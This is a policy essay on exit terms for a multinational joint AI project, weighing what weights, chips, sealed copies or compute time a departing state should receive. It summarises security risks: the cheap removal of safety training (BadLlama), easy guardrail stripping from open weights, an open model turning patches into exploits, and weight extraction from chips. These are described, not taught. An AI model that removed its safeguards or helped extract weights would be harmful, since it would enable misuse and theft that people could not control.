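*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental. According to Peacock and colleagues' summary, longer notice periods were more common where members had a strong incentive to break their promises. Negotiators thus seem to believe that exit terms affect behaviour, and to slow exit down where they expect trouble, but the pattern does not show whether exit terms actually have that effect.

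Peacock and colleagues studied whether exit terms affect who signs. They read the withdrawal clauses of 619 environmental agreements and recorded which states had signed each one. About 34% of the agreements required exactly twelve months' notice, just over a quarter required less, only about 2% required more, and about 36% specified no notice period. They then modelled each state's decisions to sign between 2004 and 2014, taking account of the agreement's subject, its popularity and how strict its obligations were.

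States were more likely to sign agreements that required longer notice before withdrawal. Compared with agreements requiring twelve months' notice, the odds that a state would sign were over ten times higher for those requiring more and about a sixth as high for those requiring less. The odds were also lower for agreements that specified no notice period. This evidence suggests that governments want to be able to leave an agreement, but want their partners to give long notice before leaving.

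The tenfold figure is weak evidence. Two per cent of 619 is about a dozen agreements, and when the researchers ran the same model on 1994 to 2004, long notice periods were associated with fewer signatures. They suggest that the effect changed over time, but a few unusual agreements in either decade could also have reversed the result.

The researchers also found that states preferred clauses they already knew, a finding that may be more useful to someone drafting an AI treaty. A state that had signed four agreements with a given notice period had roughly twice the odds of signing another with that period as a state that had signed only one. The researchers suggest this is because the same legal advisers work on many treaties and like what they have approved before. A clause that gives a departing state model weights would be new to all of these advisers, though the researchers expect habit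 to matter less when the stakes are high.

### What the record of withdrawals shows

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have compiled the fullest record of states leaving international organisations. They searched news archives for exits from formal organisations, meaning treaty bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, and checked the results against the organisations' own records. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), they count 488 exits since 1914 across 534 organisations. About a fifth were suspensions by the organisation. The other 387, up to 2022, were withdrawals, or three or four a year worldwide.

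States threaten to withdraw from agreements far more often than they actually leave. By one calculation, they do not carry out about 90% of these threats. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. It won lower costs for itself, especially compared with China, and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. That year President Trump also threatened to leave NATO, and the other allies sped up their planned increases in defence spending.

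States that leave tend to want different policies from the other members and to be losing power. The proposed explanation for the second pattern is that a declining state expects its bargaining position to get worse, so it presses its demands early, while a rising state can wait. About half of the states that leave eventually return. In the data, states are no more likely to leave organisations with stronger enforcement.

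A small member of a joint AI project would fit this description of a likely leaver fairly well. Having closed its own laboratories, it would be weaker outside the project each year, so if it means to threaten the majority, it should do so soon. A right to a fixed share would slow that decline and might give it a reason to wait. This is inferred from the theory, since the data include no such project.

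The record may reassure people who fear that a withdrawal clause will empty an organisation. It does not show that exit rights are harmless, for several reasons:

- The sample contains only organisations that governments managed to create. Talks that failed because the exit terms were too harsh, or too generous, leave no trace in it.
- Negotiators choose exit terms to suit the problem. If they demand long notice where cheating is tempting, such treaties may break down more often than others even though the long notice helped.
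- A threat that never reached the newspapers is hard to find. If a minister hints privately at leaving and the others give way, the organisation looks calm.
- Leavers from most international organisations take little or nothing of value. They lose a vote and stop paying dues.

The last of these matters most here. We cannot infer from a low rate of departure among states that would leave with nothing how many would leave if the treaty gave them a frontier model and the chips to run it. Assigning exit terms at random would settle the question, but no one will run that experiment on governments.

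### How a run starts

Even members who are content with a project may leave it if they expect others to leave first. Bankers call this a run. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained in 1983 how a run can destroy a sound bank, and one could also destroy a project that pays members who leave.

Suppose ten members each hold a claim of 10, payable when they leave. Staying is worth 15 to each of them if all ten stay. The project can pay out only 60, because the rest of its money is in buildings and half-finished training runs. If every member trusts the others to stay, nobody leaves, since 15 is better than 10.

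Then a rumour spreads that several members are about to leave. The first six to leave would get 10 each and empty the fund. The last four would get nothing, and the project would be bankrupt. If all ten rushed to leave in random order, each would have a 60% chance of collecting 10, an average of 6. That is much worse than 15, but better than waiting while the others leave and getting nothing. So a member who fears that others will leave has reason enough to leave too, whether or not the rumour is true.

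Paying 6 to every member that leaves removes the advantage of leaving first. Ten payments of 6 come to 60, so the fund cannot run out, and a member can wait to see what the others do without risking its money.

The project could still unravel slowly. Suppose that staying is worth 1.5 to a member for each member still in the project, itself included. Staying is then worth 15 with ten members and 9 with six. If a member that leaves gets 10, staying becomes the worse choice after four departures. If it gets 6, staying becomes the worse choice after seven. Lowering the payout makes the project sturdier, but it always gives a small state less protection against hold-up.

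A treaty could instead limit how many members may leave at once. If the project in the example paid 10 to the first three leavers and then barred further exits for a year, the seven who remained would each have 10.5, more than they could get by leaving, so they would have no reason to run. Diamond and Dybvig showed that suspending payments works well when the bank knows how many customers truly need their money. When it doesn't know, suspension will keep some of those customers from withdrawing. The project might likewise block a fourth member that wants to leave because it believes the project is about to build something catastrophic.

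Paying in instalments, as Intelsat did, is a milder remedy. An AI treaty could add a window during which the project treats all withdrawal notices as if they had arrived on the same day. If the fund is short, the project makes the same cut to each of those leavers' payments.

A project can run out of chips to give departing members, just as it can run out of money, but it can give every one of them a copy of the weights. A right to a copy therefore doesn't in itself give members a reason to leave before others do. They might still hurry if they expected the project to tighten its rules after the first member took a copy, or if each departure left the remaining members with a larger electricity bill.

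Runs on international organisations seem to be rare. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that one state's withdrawal does not usually prompt others, and that clusters of departures usually come from wider turmoil or from one country leaving several bodies at once. Statistical work on withdrawals since 1945, some of it their own, has given contagion more weight, so the question is still open. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), they also doubt that there is any general link between withdrawals and the end of an organisation. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, identifies two exceptions: the risk rises when a larger share of the members leaves, or when a key member leaves, such as the leading regional power. These organisations had no fund for departing members to empty, so their members had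 less reason to try to leave first than members of an AI project might.

### Kibbutzim: leaving with almost nothing

Israeli kibbutzim are communes whose members traditionally owned everything in common and received equal incomes. A member who left gave up any claim to the land, houses and factories, and usually received at most a modest allowance. *The Limits of Equality* (2008), by the economist Ran Abramitzky, studies how the kibbutzim survived.

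Equal pay gives a group's most able members the most reason to leave, since they could earn more elsewhere. Abramitzky followed individuals between the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995 and found that the more educated and skilled were more likely to leave their kibbutz. Shared wealth kept some of them from leaving. A member who left a rich kibbutz would give up a good house, a pool and a share in a profitable factory. In the late 1980s a debt crisis wiped out much of this wealth, but hit some kibbutzim harder than others. Those that stayed richer lost fewer members and kept members' incomes more equal.

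This is the best evidence that forfeiture holds a group together, because it compares many similar communities after a shock that hit some harder than others. It also shows that forfeiture stops working once the share a member would lose is worth little. A joint AI project that relied on it would therefore be least able to keep its members after a failed training run, when it most needed them to stay.

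A kibbutz only partly resembles a joint state project. Its members pooled their property and accepted an equal income, somewhat as states would pool their programmes. But an engineer who left a kibbutz still had her skills and a national economy to use them in, whereas a state that had closed its laboratories would have to rebuild them. Each kibbutz member also had one vote, and no member owned the land the factory stood on. Many members were born on their kibbutz and never had to decide whether to join on those terms. Abramitzky's results are therefore better evidence about keeping members than about attracting them, which makes them less relevant to a small government deciding whether to sign.

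### Companies that locked in their owners' money

The same argument has run through business law for several centuries. In an ordinary partnership, any partner could usually end the business and demand the value of his share, and so could a dead partner's heirs. If the remaining partners could not raise the cash, they had to sell business assets such as the workshop. Shareholders in a corporation cannot do this. They can sell their shares to someone else, but the money they invested stays in the company.

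Margaret Blair argued in *Locking in Capital* (2003) that this was a main reason why American businesses turned to the corporate form in the nineteenth century. Factories, railways and sales networks took years to pay for themselves and were worth far more whole than in pieces. One of her cases is the Singer sewing-machine company, which its two quarrelling partners turned into a corporation in 1863. Isaac Singer died twelve years later, leaving more than twenty children by several women. They fought over his shares in the company rather than its factories, and the factories kept running.

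Henry Hansmann, Reinier Kraakman and Richard Squire traced the legal rules back to Rome in *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (2006). They call the protection against owners who want their money out "liquidation protection". They also describe how whoever controls the company can exploit an owner who cannot withdraw, by paying himself a large salary and never declaring a dividend. A minority shareholder in that position faces the same hold-up problem as B.

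Large numbers of small and medium-sized firms chose an intermediate form of company when the law offered one. *Putting the Corporation in Its Place* (2007), by Timothy Guinnane, Ron Harris, Naomi Lamoreaux and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal, describes the private limited companies that Germany introduced in 1892 and Britain and France adopted later. Owners of these companies could write their own rules on leaving and on selling shares. They evidently wanted some lock-in, but less than a standard corporation imposed.

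Like these firms, a joint AI project is worth more whole than divided, because its chips and trained model are more valuable together. A member with the power to break up the project could destroy a great deal of value to recover a little, which is a good argument against letting any member that leaves force a sale. But a state that wanted to leave would be worse off than an investor locked into a company. The investor has risked money and can usually sell his shares, with courts to enforce the sale. The state would have given up its own capacity to build AI and might find no buyer for its share.

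The Dutch East India Company is a closer match, because a government created it and it both traded and fought wars. Its 1602 charter allowed investors to withdraw their money after ten years. When the time came, the directors persuaded the Dutch government to cancel this right, because paying investors out would have meant selling ships and forts in Asia. Investors who wanted to leave had to find a buyer for their shares on the Amsterdam exchange. The company lasted nearly two centuries despite breaking the promise on which its first investors had put in their money.

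### The Nouns DAO split

In September 2023 Nouns DAO, an online collective that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, let its members leave with a proportional share of its common treasury. Every day the collective auctions a cartoon picture, called a Noun, and puts the proceeds in the treasury. Each Noun carries one vote on how to spend the money. By 2023 many holders thought the majority was wasting it.

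The collective adopted a rule to protect the minority. If holders of 20% of the Nouns handed them in, the collective would split, and everyone else would have a week to join the leavers on the same terms. The leavers would receive their proportional share of the treasury in a new collective, from which each could withdraw the cash.

Holders of more than half of the Nouns left. According to press reports at the time, they held 472 Nouns and took about $27 million from a treasury of around $50 million. Each Noun's share of the treasury was worth more than Nouns had been selling for, so traders bought Nouns and left with the others to collect the difference. This was not a run like the one in the ten-member example, because everyone received the same amount per Noun and nobody gained by leaving early. The original collective survived with much less money, and further splits followed.

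Software paid departing members automatically from a shared fund of digital currency, and anyone could join by buying a picture. A group of governments with data centres is very different, so the case is weak evidence of how loyal states would be. It does show that a fair payout protects a group only while membership is worth more than the payout. MacAskill's draft treaty would also let later members buy equity. If those shares carried a right to leave with part of the project, and that part was worth more than the shares cost, some buyers would join just to take it.

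### How much notice

A notice period gives the remaining members time to bargain with the leaver or prepare for its absence. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most international organisations require six months to a year, and they advise members to use that time to try to change the leaver's mind. Arms treaties have often required less notice.

| Agreement | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
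| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, none expiring before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, held back, and left in 2003; many states dispute that it has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody has left |
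| New START, 2010 | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty has since expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after a first three years | The United States has left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year | Nobody has left |

Finke proposes a four-month withdrawal period for a treaty that caps the computing power used in AI training. MIRI's draft sets twelve months and Miotti's sets six. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

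He reaches it by imagining the case in which a member would most want to leave. A country outside the treaty, until now well behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, although the quickest plan for a one-gigawatt centre allows twelve. If a member gives notice the day construction starts, the member's obligations end at about the time the outsider can begin training.

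That leaves the members no time to discover the building site. If they learn of it two months late, a member that gives notice is free two months after the outsider starts. Finke accepts that the calculation changes if members can monitor chips in other countries or if building gets faster. He also assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. If China stayed outside the treaty, four months' notice would use up more than half of a lead of that size, and MIRI's twelve months would use up all of it.

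By the measures available in 2026, AI changes a lot in four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of task the best models complete four times out of five was doubling every 4.2 months, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, it nearly doubles during Finke's four-month notice period and grows about sevenfold in a year. The measure covers mainly software tasks, and a doubling in task length does not mean a model is twice as useful or dangerous. Still, if a member gave a year's notice, the project would change greatly before it left.

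Under a compute cap, a state that gives notice spends the notice period waiting to train on its own machines, but in a joint project it would still have engineers in the building and perhaps a licensed copy of each new model at home. A long notice period would therefore let it leave knowing far more than it did when it gave notice. A short one is also a problem, since four months is little time to value a share, ship chips, and replace the keys to the weights. Intelsat gave itself three months after a member's departure just to state the sum it owed.

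The treaty could end a leaver's rights and obligations at different times. A leaver might lose its vote and its access to new research on the day it gives notice, keep using the models it already has, and remain bound by the ban on training its own for six months or a year. The others would get time to prepare without sharing any more research with a future rival. But each month of waiting sets the leaver back further than it would in a slower field, and a year's wait might make the right to leave almost worthless as insurance. Letting the leaver build a data centre while it waits would reduce the setback, and the risk would be small as long as inspectors could confirm that nobody had started training there.

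Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the Non-Proliferation and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties. The naval treaty is an awkward precedent, because Japan used its termination clause as early as it could and a naval race followed. It is better evidence for a fixed term during which no party may leave than for having no exit at all. Without the withdrawal clause, Finke's plan would amount to such a term, since the cap would last five years and the parties could then extend it by two more or let it end.

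His reasoning suits a cap, where the main excuse for leaving is that an outsider is catching up. Applied to a joint project, it would remove the right to leave when a small member most needed it. If nobody outside could build frontier AI, a member that had closed its own laboratories would have no other supplier, and the majority could impose harsher terms for staying.

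## What weights and computing power give a leaver, and what they spread

In the example of states A and B, each share had a fixed value, but the value of a real copy of the weights depends on how good the model is, how many chips the leaver can run it on, and which models other countries can download for free. The same three factors largely determine how dangerous it is to hand over the copy.

### What a copy allows and what it lacks

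A state that holds the weights can run the model for any purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on when developers should publish weights, points out that the holder can also modify or adapt the model. A government could teach the model the country's laws and language, or change the alignment target.

Changing what a model will agree to do costs very little compared with training it from scratch. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Altering today's far larger frontier models would cost more, but still only a tiny fraction of what the project spent to train them.

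The leaver needs chips to run the model. If the model has two trillion weights of one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Using 32 chips would leave some memory for the model's calculations and would cost about $1 million at 2025 prices. These chips could serve a small team, but a government that wanted the model in every hospital and tax office would need many thousands.

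A state that left with a copy of the system would also need engineers to run it and notice when it went wrong. Its copy would stay as it was on the day of departure, while the project trained a successor.

A model that is advanced enough could make up for some of these gaps. MacAskill's draft treaty assumes that the project is heading towards AI that can do AI research. A leaver with such a model and enough chips could use it to develop a successor, so its copy might lose value much more slowly than the figures for today's models suggest.

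### How long a copy keeps its value

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159.4. At that rate, a leaver that made no progress of its own would fall about 13 points behind the newest models in a year. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

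Free models would catch up with the copy sooner than that. Several companies, many of them Chinese, publish weights that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made its own estimate for hacking and other cyber tasks.

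| What the test covers | Reported | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber tasks (AISI) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure for general ability may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a poorer version.

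Open-weight models seem to have taken longer to match GPT-5, about six to eight months. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, just below GPT-5. Its successor from April, Kimi K2.6, scores 151.6. The estimate is rough because the margins of error on these scores are several points wide.

If other developers kept racing and publishing, a copy of the project's newest model would probably stay ahead of freely downloadable models for four to eight months. This is an inference from companies' models, and a project further ahead of its rivals would give a leaver a longer lead. Even so, if a state had to give twelve months' notice and lost access to new models on the day it did so, it might leave with a model no better than one it could download.

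A copy would keep its value much longer if frontier training outside the project were illegal, as it would be under MacAskill's draft. No such ban has ever existed, so this too is inference. Suppose outsiders may train a model with at most 10^27 FLOP, and the project uses 10^29, a hundred times as much. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds a year, the estimate MIRI's drafters use, outsiders would match the project's model after about 4.2 years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). They might take longer if the project had hired the people who would have found the better methods.

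For those four years, the leaver would be the only state outside the project with such a model. It would fall behind its former partners as they trained new versions, but countries that the project had shut out would have no other supplier. The leaver could sell them access or use its copy as the starting point for a rival programme. A ban on outside training would therefore make a copy more valuable to a leaver and give the other members a stronger reason to refuse to let it keep one.

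### What a second copy puts at risk

The project can cut off a remote user within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it cannot recall weights that a state has already copied. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that published weights resemble encryption software more than centrifuges, because people can pass them on instantly, and that governments should therefore focus their controls on hardware. A copy held by one government would become just as hard to control if somebody leaked it.

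Cyberattacks are the clearest current example of what could go wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. In the framework's 2025 version, one way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. The rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, but AISI reports that two other closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing.

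A state with its own copy of such a model could remove the project's safeguards. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the guardrails from open-weight models, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that this is easy when no one controls access. A government is more accountable than an anonymous downloader, but a later government might have different plans for the model.

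Harmful uses may also need far fewer chips than useful ones. When a developer publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw before users install the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A leaver with 32 chips could probably produce many such attacks, even though it could not run its health service on a frontier model.

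The danger the copy adds depends on how soon others would have the same abilities anyway. If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, they would reach Astra's level around March or April 2027. A state that left with Astra's weights in September 2026 would then have had a lead of about half a year over the public. The lead could well be longer. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3, probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model when it was released, but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

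A single figure for the lag can mislead, because the lag varies by task. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February on narrow cyber tasks, but only about as well as one from the previous November on long exercises in simulated networks, which are closer to a real attack. Defenders use the months before an ability becomes public to find and repair weak points, so even a short head start for an attacker would matter. Under a ban on outside training, that head start could last for years.

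### Guarding another site

Even a leaver that never misuses its copy of the weights gives spies another place to steal them from. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what most needs doing in AI security. Its top priority is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from their advice, although independent reviewers checked the paper with this in mind.

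An example with invented numbers shows how the risk of theft grows with the number of sites. Suppose spies have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from a well-guarded site. Over five years, the chance of a theft is 23% with one site, 40% with two and 90% with nine. If the project has one such site and the leaver's site is less secure, with a 15% chance each year, the five-year chance of a theft from at least one of them is 66%. The calculation treats each site and each year as independent. It also assumes that the weights are still worth stealing after five years, which is plausible under a ban but not in an open race.

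RAND, an American research organisation, divides the security of weights into five levels, and the highest, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable states. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the project would keep the weights in sealed-off networks called weight enclaves, each inside a single building. Operators could send requests in and get answers out, but a limit on outgoing data would make it hard to smuggle out the weights. If the weights took up 2,000 gigabytes and the enclave let out 2 gigabytes a day, a thief would need almost three years to copy them all.

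The standard allows several enclaves but no direct network connection between them. Anything above the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. A departing state would therefore collect its copy on a guarded drive and need its own enclave to open it. Building one could take a long time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a RAND study's view that security against the strongest states could take many years. The paper also favours keeping weights in very few places, because outsiders can monitor how people use a model only if they can watch every machine that runs it.

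The project could refuse to release the copy until inspectors had approved the leaver's enclave. This would reduce the risk of theft, but if the host state's experts did the inspecting, they could keep finding faults until the model was out of date. Building and approving the enclave while the state was still a member would be safer for both sides.

### The argument for some spread

Some people think it would be worse for one state to hold the technology alone than for it to spread. In the online discussion of Forethought's report on Intelsat, a reader suspected that a multinational project could hardly stop its technology from spreading, and that this alone might rule the idea out. Someone defending the report replied that some kinds of spread might be good because they would make power less concentrated. They added that members of a joint project have less reason to develop frontier AI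 themselves and perhaps publish it.

That second argument also applies to states that leave. A state that leaves with nothing again has its old reason to build frontier AI, and it could publish the result to weaken its former partners. Giving it a working copy might make it less likely to start building again, though it could publish that copy too. A treaty can forbid publication and set a penalty, but the penalty would not undo the release.

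A departing member's copy of the model is a fairly weak check on a dominant host. A small state running a few hundred instances of last year's model would not seriously restrain a government running millions of instances of this year's. The small state would have more influence if several members ran the model at home while still in the project, since the host would then gain less by cutting off any one of them.

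Haydn Belfield's proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would allow this, because a licensed body in each member state would hold the weights. Each body could adapt the model for local uses and sell access to it. Belfield compares the arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations, supervised by the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agency for AI would check that licensed bodies did not pass the model on or train it in ways that gave it dangerous abilities.

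The comparison with nuclear fuel works less well once a state leaves. A reactor uses up its fuel, so the supplier can pressure the operator by withholding the next delivery, but a model can run indefinitely on the same weights. The project could still withhold the next version, which would hurt a leaver within months in an open race but much more slowly under a ban.

Belfield expects the United States to make the main decisions and consult its allies, which can always withdraw, but he proposes no rule for a member's licence after it withdraws. If the licence lapsed and the inspectors left, the state would keep the weights with less supervision than before. It would be better to let the former member keep its licence for as long as it accepted inspections. The project could enforce this by cutting off updates and replacement chips if the state refused them.

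His plan would also create convenient times to leave. Every one to two years, the project would buy a new generation of chips and train a new model, with a new decision to invest each time. A member could leave between rounds with its share of the old chips, which the project would be passing on anyway. The others would then not have to dismantle a cluster in the middle of a training run.

### What a share of the chips would do

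Chips are easier to control than weights because inspectors can count and locate them, and a state that receives 20,000 chips cannot turn them into 40,000. However, the remaining members lose more when a leaver takes chips, because they no longer have the chips they hand over.

Belfield's forecasts include a cluster of a million H100s using about a gigawatt of power. A member with a 2% share would leave with 20,000 chips and need about 20 megawatts to run them. Under the assumptions MIRI's drafters use, those chips would take about 19 months to perform 10^27 FLOP, the limit in MacAskill's draft. But they could run more than 600 instances of the two-trillion-number model at once, and each instance could serve many users. A small share of chips is therefore much more useful for running AI than for catching up with the project.

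In an open race, chips may well be worth more to a leaver than weights, because it could download a model a few months behind the frontier and run it on its own hardware. Older chips would remain useful, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Under a ban, the free models would improve more slowly, and a leaver with only chips would be much further behind.

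A leaver's chips also fall behind the project's over time. If a state left with 2% of the project's chips and bought no more, while the project tripled its computing power every year, the state would have less than a tenth of 1% of the project's computing power after three years. A promise of 2% of the time on whatever machines the project was using would keep pace with its growth, but only while the host kept the promise.

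### Owning machines and sharing time: EuroHPC

The EU already separates ownership of computers from the right to use them. EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing body, buys machines together with participating countries. Under its 2021 founding regulation, EuroHPC owns the most powerful ones, but each is housed in a computing centre in an EU country. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running such a machine, and the host country pays the rest, alone or with other countries in a consortium.

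The EU's share of the computing time is proportional to its share of the cost. If it pays half, it gets half the time, and the host or consortium gets the other half. Countries in a consortium agree how to divide their part. About ten countries share half of the time on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and most of them host no part of the machine. Norway and Turkey can belong to EuroHPC and join a consortium, but as non-EU countries they cannot host a machine.

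EuroHPC must usually own a top supercomputer for at least five years. Its board may then sell it elsewhere, scrap it, or transfer it to the host's computing centre, which pays the remaining value. The minimum is four years for quantum computers and machines built for industry. Smaller machines, which EuroHPC owns jointly with the host country, go to the host's centre for their remaining value once fully depreciated. A joint AI project could use similar rules to settle in advance who gets the old chips and at what price.

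A member may leave EuroHPC on six months' notice, after which it cannot change its mind. It still has to meet obligations that EuroHPC approved or took on before the notice, but the article on leaving does not entitle it to payment or to any part of a machine. If a host country left, EuroHPC would still own the supercomputer on its territory, and under the hosting agreement any dispute would go to the EU's Court of Justice. What a departing consortium member kept would depend on its agreement with the other countries.

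A leaver might lose less than this suggests. The regulation opens the EU's share of the computing time to users anywhere in the EU, and in countries associated with certain EU programmes, whether or not their government belongs to EuroHPC. Scientists in an EU country that left EuroHPC could apparently still apply. A joint AI project could promise former members similar access, though most of them would have no wider union to rely on.

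A right to computing time also has limits under EuroHPC's rules. The EU can claim direct access to a machine for emergencies, security or defence, and other users may then have to wait. The European Commission can reduce the EU's funding, or start winding up EuroHPC, if the other members fail to pay their share. The 2021 regulation establishes the body only until the end of 2033. A state that owned chips at home would face none of these risks, but it would have to maintain and replace the chips itself.

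The EU is now extending the arrangement to AI. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended EuroHPC's rules in January, and the European Commission says EuroHPC can now support "AI Gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running advanced models. According to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), the change lets the EU own a share of the computing time, which then goes to European start-ups. Governments that want guaranteed access to compute are evidently willing to accept computing time instead of chips, at least when their partners are bound by the same courts.

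### Terms between a full share and nothing

One option between giving a leaver the project's newest model and giving it only money is to offer a model that is about a year old. By then the project would know more about the model's faults, and defenders would have had time to prepare for what it can do. Such a model would be no better than freely available models in an open race, but under a ban it could be very useful to a state that had closed its laboratories. The members could lengthen or shorten the delay depending on the danger.

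The leaver could also be given a sealed copy, which it could run but not read, alter or pass on. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for protecting weights eighth among their priorities. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes several ways to tie a model to its hardware. A chip can decrypt the weights only inside a protected area, or the model can depend on tiny physical differences that make each chip unique. Taalas, a chip company, goes further and builds a single model permanently into the silicon. Its chips produce about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as ordinary AI chips.

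Such a copy could solve a problem with giving weights to a state that leaves over the alignment target. The state could keep using the model it had agreed to, and a later government could not retrain it for weapons work. But nobody could repair the model either, and the state would have to trust that the project had not hidden a way to switch it off.

Current seals are too weak to rely on. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that an attacker with physical access can recover unencrypted weights from a chip's memory by probing the hardware or bypassing its built-in software, even when the chip's protections are on. A departing government would have the chips in its own building and as much time as it liked. A model built into the silicon would be harder to extract, but a well-equipped laboratory might still be able to do it.

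The project could require a sealed copy to get regular approval to keep running, and withhold approval if the leaver tampered with the copy. That would also let the project switch off the leaver's AI during a quarrel, much as it could cut off remote access. Without such a requirement, a copy tied to particular chips would still stop working when the chips wore out, so the leaver would have some years to find a replacement.

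| What the leaver gets | Independence it restores | What it spreads | Can the project take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model about a year old | Almost none in an open race, where free models are as good; a good deal under a ban, if the leaver has chips | Abilities that defenders have had a year to prepare for | No |
| A sealed copy that it can only run | Steady use of one model, without the ability to retrain or repair it | Use of that model; the full weights if the seal fails | Only if the copy needs regular approval |
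| Guaranteed remote access | Use of current models for as long as the host allows it | Only what the project lets users do, plus any knowledge they gain | Yes, within hours |
| Chips without weights | Good use of free models in an open race, and some training; less under a ban | General computing power, which inspectors can count | Not easily once the chips are in the leaver's territory, unless they have remote locks |
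| Weights without chips | Little until the leaver can buy or rent chips | The model's full abilities, to the leaver and to anyone who steals the file | No |

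## Whether exit terms would be honoured

A state that leaves a joint AI project will probably be on bad terms with the members that owe it weights, chips or money, and no international court can seize these on its behalf. Whether it gets its share will therefore depend largely on how it could retaliate if the others refused, and members differ greatly in their power to do so.

### Three members of MacAskill's project

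The United States would not need an exit clause, because half the computing power would be on its soil. The developers that Forethought suggests as contractors (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are all American or American-owned. An American government could announce that it was leaving, post guards at the data centres and keep running them.

MacAskill proposes kill switches and a divided key to prevent this, but once the founders have unlocked the weights and the model is running, the host might be able to extract them from the chips' memory. The kill switches would have to work before the host could disconnect them, and the other leaders would have to be willing to use them on an ally. If the United States left, it would still lose the half of the compute that is abroad, and perhaps its partners' chipmaking supplies.

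The Netherlands would have about 2% of the equity if the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, but its power comes mainly from ASML's chipmaking machines. MacAskill says chip-supply states could threaten to stop deliveries to the United States, supply China instead, ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, or close their markets to AI products. The Netherlands could do these things whether or not the treaty mentioned withdrawal.

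Dutch leverage has limits. Chip factories could keep using the machines they have, at least until they needed ASML's engineers and spare parts. ASML also makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate. The project would want ASML to expand production and its host governments to guarantee supplies, and a Dutch threat to stop deliveries would weaken as more machines were delivered.

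New Zealand has almost no chip industry. It could stop paying, recall its engineers and withhold its piece of the key, but any six of the other eight founders could still unlock the weights, so it would leave with whatever the others chose to give it.

Exit rights therefore protect weak members less than is usually claimed. New Zealand needs the right most and is least able to enforce it. The right would still have some value, because if one small member were cheated, the others would see that their own shares were unsafe. MacAskill suggests that the smaller democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington. If its members agreed to treat a refusal to pay any of them as a breach against all, New Zealand could use some of the Netherlands' leverage. But a Dutch government probably would not halt its most valuable exports over another country's 2% share.

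### A share that is also a source of power

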